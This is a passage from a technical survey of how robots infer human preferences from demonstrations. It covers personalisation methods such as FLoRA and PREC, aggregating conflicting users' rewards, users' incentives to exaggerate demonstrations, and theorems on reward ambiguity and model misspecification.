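DROID came about 90% closer than the next best method to the goal, which all the planners share, and its routes matched the planners' routes better overall. Other methods did slightly better on the two measures that most directly reflect an individual planner's choices, and training a separate model for each planner gave the best log-likelihood. The evidence that DROID learned the shared task is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it learned personal strategies it could apply elsewhere.

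The planners may also have used few distinct strategies. When Jayanthi and colleagues compared the planners statistically, only seven of the 666 pairs differed significantly, and five of those involved the same planner. With so few days per planner, the test could easily have missed real differences. The planners also worked on different terrain, which could explain some of the significant differences. DROID still needs strategy labels, which the researchers supplied by treating each planner as one strategy, and it assumes that a planner's preferences never change.

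### Newer ways to draw the line

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the distinction between what to do and how to do it, but has changed how the robot obtains that distinction. One solution is to fix the task reward in advance. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that can already do its job, then teaches it one user's style through comparisons in which the user picks the better of two short runs.

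Simply retraining the reward function on these comparisons can erase the original goal. In a simulated example, the robot could close a drawer, and 200 comparisons favoured approaching from the right. Retraining taught it to avoid the left side, but the reward for closing the drawer largely disappeared. A robot following the new reward might push against the table instead. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

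FLoRA leaves the original network untouched and adds a small correction to each layer. If W is a layer's table of weights, the new table is

W + B × A

where B and A are two thin tables, and only they change during training. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 entries. With the thickness of 16 that the researchers used, B and A together have 8,192. The limited size of the correction does the job of MSRD's penalty, keeping the personal part from overwhelming the task.

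A real four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person was then trained to stay on one side. It followed successfully in 65% of runs with FLoRA and 10% after ordinary retraining. Another method, which generates extra training data, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided in 40% of runs, compared with 10% for FLoRA. Preserving the original task can also make the robot learn the new preference less well. In the simulated drawer task with 200 comparisons, FLoRA kept more of the original reward than retraining did but scored worse on the new preference. A program answered the comparisons in all these tests.

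This approach avoids the ambiguity in MSRD's split because someone has already specified the task reward. But the robot can no longer discover the goal by comparing people who pursue it differently, which is what made MSRD attractive.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, still look for the shared part in the demonstrations, but they define it as a set of forbidden states. Drivers may prefer fast or scenic routes, for instance, while all of them keep off the pavement. The algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different reward weights, then tests whether forbidding each unvisited state would make the observed behaviour more probable. If no one ever takes an open shortcut, for example, a ban is a better explanation than chance.

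In a small grid world with two simulated kinds of traveller, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, the method correctly inferred that neither could enter the water. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had happened to go there. This is another case of the shared-habit problem, in which a robot can't easily tell what people must not do from what they had no reason to do. Allowing for two kinds of traveller instead of one reduced the average error in the inferred constraints only from 0.027 to 0.023, a small change compared with the variation between runs. Researchers must also specify how many kinds of traveller there are.

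*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the personal strategy in the policy and lets users describe it in words. The policy is trained for one task, such as wiping a table, and has an extra input that sets the style. A second network places every demonstration on a scale and is trained so that the distance between two demonstrations is proportional to the difference between their movements. When a user asks for "a bit more pressure", a language model picks a new point on the scale. It needs descriptions of only the two extremes, such as the gentlest and the firmest wipe.

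The method came closer to the requested style than policies that received the instruction directly, unless those policies had trained on descriptions of every style in the data. But one scale can't represent a request to wipe both firmly and slowly. A language model also wrote all the test requests, so it is unclear how well the method works for real users. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could make such systems easier to compare. It gives robots the task and the preference as separate pieces of text. For example, the task might be to put a mug on the table, and the preference to turn its handle outwards. The benchmark includes 37 preferences and defines a preference as something that constrains how the robot achieves a goal without replacing the goal.

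That definition sets by convention what MSRD was designed to infer. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives each demonstrator a separate reward function, with no common goal. It assumes that the logarithms of the demonstrators' action probabilities are combinations of a few shared building blocks. One person's demonstrations can therefore help the robot understand another's behaviour in places the second person never visited, even if the two want different things. With 128 demonstrators, this method was up to 13 times faster than fitting each separately.

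## What should a robot learn when people's goals conflict?

MSRD and FLAIR look for a goal that all the demonstrators share. Ruth will go a long way round to keep coffee off a laptop and Omar won't, so they may not have a common goal. Without assuming one, a robot has to learn several reward functions. If Ruth and Omar share the robot, someone has to decide which reward function it should act on.

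### Sorting people into groups

Multiple-intention IRL assumes that the demonstrators belong to a few groups, each with its own reward function, and that nobody has told the robot who belongs to which. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced the approach in 2011, and Nikolaidis and colleagues used a similar one in 2015 to sort people who work alongside a robot into types. The algorithm begins with a rough guess at each group's reward and then repeats two steps:

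1. It calculates how probable each person's demonstrations are under each group's reward, and puts the person in the group that explains them best.
2. It refits each group's reward to the demonstrations of its current members.

The procedure stops when nobody changes group. Suppose four people have each made ten trips with the mug, and took the long route nine, eight, two and one times. The robot starts with two guesses, D = 0.5 and D = −0.5, so a long trip has a probability of 0.62 under the first and 0.38 under the second. The record with nine long trips is about 55 times as probable under the first guess as under the second, and the record with eight is about 20 times as probable, so those two people form the first group. The other two people form the second group, because their records are more probable under the second guess by the same ratios. The first group took the long route on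 17 of its 20 trips, which gives a new D of ln(17/3) = 1.73, and the second group took it on 3 of 20, which gives −1.73. Nobody changes group in the next round. Pooling all 40 trips would have given a D of zero.

The result depends on the starting guesses. If both groups start with the same reward, everyone fits both equally well, and the algorithm never separates the groups. The robot also needs a record of which trips belong to the same person. If it sorts single trips instead of people, all the long trips will end up in one group and all the short ones in the other, and Ruth's one careless crossing will count as evidence of what Omar wants.

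The number of groups is harder to choose, because adding a group never makes the best fit to the recorded data worse, and one group per person fits best of all. Some methods, like that of Shah and colleagues, need a number from the researchers. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set only a maximum and let a score decide how many groups to use. They group people by their answers to questions about which of two trajectories is better, and they minimise

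(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the share of people's answers that their group's reward gets right. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. For example, if two groups get 90% of answers right and disagree on 40% of comparisons, the score is 0.1/1.4 = 0.071, where lower is better. Splitting one of them might raise the accuracy to 92%, but if the two new groups disagree on only 5% of comparisons, the score rises to 0.08/1.05 = 0.076, so the algorithm would keep two groups. This formula favors fewer, more distinct groups, and a different one could result in three.

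Dividing people into more groups also leaves less data for learning each group's reward. If 30 people form five groups, the robot learns each reward from an average of six people's demonstrations, and the smallest group may contain only one or two people.

### How many reward models does a population need?

Manufacturers have a practical reason to sort users into few groups. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, and repeating that for every user's personal policy would be very expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* and propose PREC, a method that serves a whole population with a handful of representative rewards. The manufacturer chooses how many rewards to use. Users label short recordings of a robot moving as good or bad rather than giving demonstrations,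 so the results are evidence about grouping people and only indirectly about learning from demonstrations.

PREC deals with the shortage of data in two ways. First, before using any labels, it trains a network on all users' recordings to predict how the robot's state changes after each action, which gives the groups a shared description of movement. Second, when it sorts the users and fits a reward to each group, much as described above, it also includes data from users outside the group, at 5% of the normal weight.

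This leak keeps small groups from fitting a reward to a few odd labels, but it also pulls them towards the majority. In a population of 30, a group of 15 gets about 5% of its weight from outsiders. For a group of two, the 28 outsiders add 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 users' worth of weight, or 41% of the total. In all four simulated environments tested, though, the least satisfied users had higher average satisfaction with the leak than without it.

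Those tests used 30 scripted users, each with a different weighting of three qualities, such as a stable posture and low energy use. A user labelled a recording good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Kim and colleagues gave each method only 50 labels per user and compared how well the methods separated users with different weightings. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27. The other methods estimated each user's preferences and then grouped the estimates, which works badly when each estimate depends on a few dozen labels.

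Kim and colleagues tested how well a few reward models serve everyone by training one policy per group and scoring it by each user's own weighting. Three or five reward models did better than either one model for everybody or a separate model for each user, even after the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. But the results varied a lot between environments. Averaged over versions with two, three and five models, mean satisfaction was 0.77 out of 1 for a one-legged hopping robot and 0.47 for a four-legged robot. Among the least satisfied 30% of users, the averages were 0.59 and 0.17.

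The advantage over personal models also depended on how much data each person provided. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of labels for the hopping robot to 500 per user, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. Five reward models are therefore a good compromise when labels are scarce or validation takes a lot of resources, but the experiment is not evidence that people fall into five types.

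### Shared objectives with personal weights

Multi-objective IRL avoids dividing people into types. It assumes that everyone cares about the same few objectives, such as speed and safety, but weights them differently:

reward of person j = w(j, speed) × speed + w(j, safety) × safety

MSRD gives each strategy its own additional reward function, whereas here only a short list of weights, one per objective, differs between users. The robot can use everyone's data to learn what counts as safe, and for a new user it has to learn only those weights.

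Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two driving routes across a city. The route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slightly slower but uses less fuel, and scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the centre totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway despite caring more about efficiency.

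An observer who inferred the driver's priorities directly from the choice would get them backwards. If the driver gives efficiency a weight of w and sustainability a weight of 1, the motorway is better whenever 0.3w is less than 0.8, so choosing it shows only that w is below about 2.7.

Weights can also help a robot decide whose demonstrations to learn from. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) estimates the weights behind each demonstrator's goal and behind a new task's goal. It then draws more often on the demonstrators whose combined goals come closest to the new goal. The method needs recordings that already include rewards, so it doesn't solve the problem of inferring what people want.

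### Learning what a named value means

In most of the research described so far, the objectives are physical quantities such as distance or time. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues instead start from named human values, such as sustainability or professionalism, which are closer to what people usually mean by "values". An agent's "value system" is the importance it gives to each value. The method first learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much each agent cares about it.

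For the first step, the robot needs comparisons. Suppose an expert says which of two trajectories is more sustainable, and by how much, ignoring everything else. The method turns this into a number y between 0 and 1 and fits a reward function R for sustainability so that

y = exp(R of first trajectory) / [exp(R of first) + exp(R of second)]

This has the same form as the noisily rational model, but y measures how much better the first trajectory is rather than how often someone would choose it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid demonstrations at this stage because these reveal too little about inferior options. Someone who always picks the most sustainable of three actions never shows which of the other two is worse, and the robot will need that information when it has to trade sustainability against something else.

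The second step does use demonstrations. With the meanings fixed, maximum entropy IRL fits each agent's weights to its behaviour.

They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism (good practice, such as preparing equipment first) against "proximity" (saving lives above all else). In the second, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, balancing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned each value's meaning from 10,000 comparisons in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the driving one. The learned meanings ranked pairs of trajectories correctly more than 98% of the time in the first simulation and every time in the second.

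The firefighters' weights came out almost exactly right, within about 0.002. The drivers' weights did not:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the algorithm gives sustainability 15% of the weight. On these roads, fast routes also tend to use less fuel, so several different weightings lead to the same choices. This is the reward ambiguity described in earlier sections, and naming the values makes it easier to overlook, because "15% sustainability" sounds like a fact about the driver. The learned weights reproduce the driver's routes perfectly for now, but if the fastest roads stopped being the most fuel-efficient, the car might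 choose a slower route that the driver doesn't want.

These are also easier conditions than a robot would face. In the first step, the comparisons came from the true rewards, so the simulated experts never made a mistake or disagreed. In the second step, the researchers gave the algorithm the agents' exact policies instead of a limited number of recorded trips.

The method depends heavily on people having named the right values beforehand. If privacy isn't on the list, the robot has to explain a privacy-conscious person's behaviour in terms of comfort or efficiency. The method also assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each name. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give fairness as a counterexample, since some people take it to mean a balance of give and take, while others take it to mean an equal division of work. The method also allows an agent to be indifferent to a value but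 not to oppose it, so it can't represent the flatmate who wants the laptop wet.

Their work with Vamplew on societies combines the two steps with grouping. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of weights for each group. It learns only from comparisons, not demonstrations, and asks people for more comparisons as it runs. In a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, 15 agents held five weightings. The algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and the groups' rewards matched 97% of the agents' preferences. In a driving task, 28 agents held 14 weightings, and four to six groups were enough to match 91% of preferences.

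The shared meanings were less reliable in the driving task. The learned definition of comfort matched only 75% of the agents' own judgements about which trajectory was more comfortable, while the definition of achievement, which meant reaching the destination, matched 89%. That error rate for comfort makes the weight a group places on it hard to interpret.

### One robot, two users

Grouping people and learning their weights is enough if each person uses the robot separately, because the robot can take the long route for Ruth and the short one for Omar. Their goals still conflict when one action affects them both, such as carrying both their mugs on one tray past a laptop they share.

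Suppose there is also a middle route that takes four steps and crosses only a corner of the laptop, with half the penalty for a full crossing. As before, each step loses a point, and a full crossing loses five points for Ruth and one for Omar.

| | Ruth | Omar | Total | Worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −6 | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Middle route | −6.5 | −4.5 | −11 | −6.5 |
| Short route | −8 | −4 | −12 | −8 |
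| Taking turns (long, then short) | −7 | −5 | −12 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the total, or equivalently the average, takes the middle route, while one that protects the worse-off person takes the long route. Taking turns is worse for both people here than the middle route, because each loses more on the other's day than they gain on their own.

The other two rules have drawbacks too. If the tray serves four people like Ruth and one like Omar, the long route has the highest total, and Omar's wishes no longer make any difference. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, the choice doesn't depend on how many people want each route. With one Ruth and a hundred Omars, the result is still the long route, which gives Ruth half a point more than the middle route but gives each Omar 1.5 points less.

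The robot may also fail to discover that a compromise exists. If Ruth and Omar always choose what suits them best, she demonstrates only the long route and he only the short one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. A robot that watches one perfectly rational person and then settles on an action eventually stops losing anything, but if it watches several, it can keep losing a fixed amount every round, because people's favourites don't show how much they would mind the alternatives. Occasional lapses help to show this. At a beta of 1, Ruth would take the middle route 35% of the time and so reveal that she hardly minds it. The paper also describes a robot that refuses to carry out an action the same person has already chosen, which forces people to reveal their second and third choices.

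### What the data leave open

No number of demonstrations can settle which of these rules is right, and the data also lack some of the figures the rules require.

Adding up Ruth's and Omar's points assumes that a point means the same for both of them, but the robot can infer only the product of beta and reward from their choices. Suppose Omar cares four times as much about everything, and his beta is a quarter of Ruth's because he is clumsier with the controls. His demonstrations would look the same, but his scores would be −24, −18 and −16 for the long, middle and short routes. Maximising the total and protecting the worse-off person would then both favour the short route.

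Protecting the worse-off person requires a common zero point as well. If Omar is three points worse off whatever the robot does, perhaps because he is already late, his scores become −9, −7.5 and −7. The middle route still has the highest total, but the rule that protects the worse-off person now selects the middle route instead of the long one. The robot can't learn about those three points from Omar's choices.

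Researchers usually fill these gaps by convention. Fickinger and colleagues assume in one of their models that each person's rewards for all the actions add up to 1. Kim and colleagues score every user between 0 and 1. If we put each person's best route at 1 and worst at 0, Ruth and Omar both give the middle route 0.75, and both rules choose it. This scaling seems reasonable for two flatmates with a tray of coffee, but it gives a mild preference for speed as much weight as a serious fear of being scalded.

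It is also an open question whose preferences should count, and how much. The laptop's owner might reasonably have a greater say than a guest, but a recording of mug trips doesn't show how much weight to give the guest's preferences. In McKinlay and colleagues' terms, these are questions of normative alignment, and somebody has to answer them before the robot can combine its users' rewards.

### Why people might exaggerate

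People may have a reason to mislead the robot once they know it combines their demonstrations. In a multi-principal assistance game, unlike in the two-player game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot maximises everyone's total reward while each person tries to maximise their own.

Suppose the robot copies the average arm speed it has seen. Ruth wants 20 centimetres per second and Omar wants 40, so honest demonstrations give 30. If Omar demonstrates honestly, Ruth can get exactly what she wants by demonstrating

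2 × 20 − 40 = 0

So she holds the arm still. Omar can answer with 2 × 40 − 0 = 80. If the arm can't go faster than 60, he demonstrates 60 and the robot moves at 30 again, but neither recording shows the speed that either person wants. For N people, the rule is to demonstrate N times the result you want, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations.

Maximum entropy IRL can be manipulated in the same way, because it matches the average feature counts in the pooled demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with two people and three features. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two had similar goals, but when their goals conflicted, an algorithm found a misleading demonstration that served the second person better. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from later that year, shows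 that a computer can find such demonstrations quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent this manipulation.

Switching to another way of combining demonstrations doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem from voting theory, by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, to cases where people care about what the robot will do later and hardly at all about the demonstration itself. In such cases, if a rule involves no chance and gives everybody a best demonstration whatever the others do, it must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. Rules that involve chance can only mix arrangements of roughly these two kinds. For example, the robot could draw lots each morning and follow the winner's wishes. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, since a person's demonstrations would matter only if they won. But this amounts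 to taking turns, which was worse for both Ruth and Omar than the middle route. The robot may therefore have to choose between reaching a good compromise and getting honest demonstrations.

Neither paper tested whether people do this. The follow-up cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples. This shows some people will exploit a system that learns from them, but flatmates may behave better because they have to live with each other and with what the robot learns.

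Lying also has a natural drawback when a demonstration has real consequences. Suppose three flatmates vote on where the robot should wait for orders, with ties broken at random. One values the kitchen at 0.5, the hall at 0.4 and the study at 0.1. If the others vote for the hall and the study, an honest vote for the kitchen produces a three-way tie worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33 on average. Voting for the hall instead guarantees 0.4, so lying gives the better result.

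Now suppose each person votes by steering the robot to a place and using it there for a day, and the robot then spends one day in the winning place. Honesty earns 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth under this change. (In the first paper, the reduction was given as only a ninth, but the later figures follow from the calculation here.) They also prove that with enough rounds of demonstration, honesty becomes the best strategy for everyone who has a clear favourite.

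The protection weakens the longer the robot works on its own. If it stays in the winning place for ten days after a single day of demonstration, a user gets 0.5 + 3.33 = 3.83 by being honest and 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 by lying. A household robot that learned from one training session and then worked for years would give its users a strong incentive to exaggerate. The incentive would be weaker if the robot kept learning from everyday use, because users would also get worse coffee on each day they gave a misleading demonstration.

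## How can a robot tell a different preference from a mistake?

Suppose Tess, a new user, takes the long route round the laptop on 70% of her trips. As with any such record, this fixes only the product of beta and D:

beta × D = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

Tess may have a mild preference and steer reliably (beta = 1, D = 0.85), or a strong preference and steer badly (beta = 0.1, D = 8.5). On this table, the robot should take the long route in both cases. But if each step loses one point, the penalty for crossing the laptop is 3.85 points in the first case and 11.5 in the second. So if the detour grows from three extra steps to four, the robot should cross the laptop if Tess's preference is mild and go round it if her preference is strong.

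Trips on the larger table would help tell these two apart, because the first Tess would take the long route 46% of the time there and the second 68%. This works only because the model assumes that people make mistakes at random, and less often when more is at stake. A joystick that always pulls to the left produces the same mistake on every trip, and the model treats that as a preference.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

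Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could infer if it assumed nothing about how people err. They modeled a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases, habits and slips. The robot knows the person's policy π and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π.

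They proved that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Even a robot that knows what Ruth would do in every situation therefore can't rule out any reward function. Observing two people with different discount factors can resolve some kinds of reward ambiguity, but more observation doesn't help here, since the proof already assumes the robot knows the whole policy.

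Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple and especially useless:

| What Ruth wants | How she plans | What a robot should do if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every action scores 0) | She acts as she does whatever the reward | Anything, since all actions tie |
| To do exactly what she does (1 point for each action she takes, 0 for any other) | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her, mistakes included |
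| To avoid what she does (−1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other) | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she would do |

The robot still has to act, and it may act very badly. Regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy would have gotten under the same reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose the robot chooses once between two routes, each worth between −1 and 1. The maximum regret is 2 points, for taking a route worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 point in that case, and no other policy has a better worst case. Without assumptions about Ruth's planner, the robot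 can't improve on that worst case even after watching her for years.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits Ruth's behaviour doesn't settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can generate Ruth's behaviour with almost no extra code, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The three pairs in the table come close to this minimum, because each consists of her behaviour plus a line or two of code. Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. If "she hates wet laptops and mostly acts accordingly" fits, so does "she loves wet laptops and mostly does the opposite of what she wants", which adds only two minus signs to the program.

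They also conjecture that an explanation most people would accept is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to describe every bias in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They did prove the result about the three simple pairs, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

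To tell a different preference from a mistake, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a roughly rational way to pursue it, and the robot can't learn it from observation alone. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody has made a mistake.

In one example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice's cards are so strong that Bob can win only if he holds one unlikely pair, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which goal she had, but only if they knew what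 each step represented.

### How far does the theorem bite?

Every practical method assumes more than the theorem does. The noisily rational model excludes two of the three useless pairs. It rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and because beta is positive, it also rules out Ruth systematically preferring the worst option. A reward for doing exactly what she does is still possible, but a robot whose reward depends on only a few features, such as steps and laptop crossings, usually can't represent it.

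The robot can settle Tess's case if she also steers the arm towards one of two targets. It has to assume that she steers equally well in both tasks and that one target is worth 2 points more to her than the other. If she reaches the better target 55% of the time, her beta is ln(0.55 / 0.45) / 2 = 0.10, so she must care a lot about the laptop. If she reaches it 88% of the time, her beta is 1 and she cares only a little. The robot can't verify either assumption from her mug trips alone.

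A robot may therefore still be able to learn rewards from imperfect people, but the theorem means that part of what it "learns" about them comes from its designers' assumptions, so it matters how much damage a wrong assumption does.

### What a wrong model of people costs

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew in what way a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed noisy rationality regardless. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality itself, which sometimes helped a robot that knew about it. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. A robot that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

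A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly judge the cheaper of two packages, and the robot infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Pete would be in the same position if his joystick couldn't reach the far side of the table. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one possible for the true reward and learns the opposite of what the person wants. Other errors of this kind do much less harm, so designers may be able to build robots that tend to make those instead.

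Some mistakes in the noisily rational model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, given enough data, a wrong beta leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in the environment where the robot learned the reward. This is why both versions of Tess want the same route on the original table. If the robot needs only the best policy, not the full ranking, the model can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation and has some chance of taking every action. Pete meets these conditions, but someone whose joystick pulls the mug over the laptop on most trips does not. The assumption that people always choose perfectly is not robust to any kind of error.

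Outside these cases, the robot needs small errors in its model of people to cause only small errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that they can cause large ones. They measured the model's error by how far its action probabilities differ from the person's, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a joystick, they could take any set of recordings and any limit on the model's error, however small, and construct a person within that limit who still led the robot to a reward with more than half of the largest possible error. This person oddly favors exactly the recorded actions, but in a band so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change.

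Real people are unlikely to have biases that line up with the recordings like this. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for milder conditions, and settled on one called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Under this condition,

expected reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

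where c is larger when the fit to the data worsens more sharply as the reward moves away from its best value. The model error is now an average over the situations the person actually encounters, so halving it halves the limit on the reward error.

They also derived upper limits on the model error that particular biases can cause, but these are loose. For a person with two possible actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.8 that the robot assumes is 0.9, the limit is 20. By the same measure, the difference between Ruth and Omar, who want opposite routes, is only 1.5.

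The experiments were more encouraging than the theoretical results. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who overestimated their control over events, and people who were still learning the task. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the robot's model of a person led to small errors in the rewards it inferred. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards the way they actually played.

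This was an easy test, however. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers pooled the ten players into one policy, then improved the robot's model by mixing in increasing amounts of that policy. A designer improving a model of people has no such policy to work from, and could correct for a bias that the user doesn't have.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. If the robot is wrong by any amount about the person's discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large. If the observed policy is slightly off, as it always is with a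 limited number of recordings, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 1.

The mug that stands on either a desk or a counter shows how such a small error can do so much damage. A reward function might give 890 points for ending a round with the mug on the desk and take away 1,000 for starting a round there. The loss comes one round later, so with a discount factor of 0.89 it counts as 890 and cancels the gain. These two terms have no effect on behaviour, so a robot that assumes a factor of 0.89 can't rule them out by watching. With a factor of 0.90, the loss counts as 900, and every round that ends with the mug on the desk loses a net 10 points. A robot that learned this reward and then planned with 0.90 would keep the mug off the desk, even for somebody who likes it there.

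A robot would go wrong in this way only if it learned a rather absurd reward. A method that scores a few features, or that prefers small rewards, would avoid learning one. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove such cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also object to measuring the difference between rewards by squared distance, since a very small reward is then close to its own opposite.

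Both sets of theorems can hold, because the optimistic one assumes that a single reward fits best, which rules out the ambiguity behind the worst cases in the pessimistic ones. The optimistic picture is probably closer to the truth for a coffee robot with three or four known features and recordings from many tables, but the pessimistic one is harder to dismiss for a large neural network that can represent almost any reward.

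### Measuring how each person errs

The test with two targets measured Tess's skill on a task where the robot already knew what she wanted. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues do the same for people who teach a simulated car to drive. They use DAgger, a method in which the robot drives and the person turns a steering wheel to show what it should have done at each moment. This teaches the robot about situations its own driving leads to, which ordinary demonstrations may never cover. But people find it hard to steer a car that doesn't respond to them, so they turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late.

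MIND MELD assumes that these errors follow a personal style that stays the same from task to task, and that the researchers know the right answer for a few calibration tasks. It works as follows:

1. Everyone corrects the same set of recorded drives. A path planner and a controller have already calculated the right steering for each moment.
2. A neural network learns to predict the gap between a person's steering and the right steering. Part of its input is a short list of numbers that describes the person's style.
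3. When a new person arrives, the network stays fixed, and the algorithm adjusts only that person's list until it explains their errors on the calibration drives.
4. On a new task, the network corrects the person's steering before the robot learns from it.

If Pete turns the wheel 30 degrees whenever the car needs 20, and does so half a second late, the robot can shrink his corrections and shift them half a second earlier.

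The researchers trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others. Each of the 42 taught three cars to reach an orange ball without hitting anything, one with MIND MELD, one with plain DAgger and one with behaviour cloning. MIND MELD improved the new participants' steering labels on the calibration drives by 38%. Its cars reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those taught with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those taught with behaviour cloning, and participants trusted them more. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late (a correlation of 0.36), which suggests the method was correcting their delays.

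Most participants were students in their early twenties, and Schrum and colleagues expect that people's styles would change over a longer period. A more basic problem for value alignment is that the method treats the planner's path as correct by definition. A driver who swings wide because she likes to stay far from obstacles will seem to be oversteering, and the robot will correct her preference along with her errors. Calibration separates skill from preference only if everyone wants the same thing during the calibration tasks.

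### Making a bad demonstration worse

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) presents a method, SSRR, that doesn't need right answers. It assumes that adding random noise to a person's behaviour makes it worse at whatever the person was trying to do. If Pete's mug drifts over the corner of the laptop, random jolts to the arm will usually make it drift further. By comparing his trips with noisier versions of them, the robot can infer which changes make a trip worse, and then make the opposite changes.

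SSRR first uses adversarial IRL to learn a rough reward and a policy that imitates the demonstrations. It replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, from none to all, and scores the resulting runs with the rough reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to these scores:

score at noise level η = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

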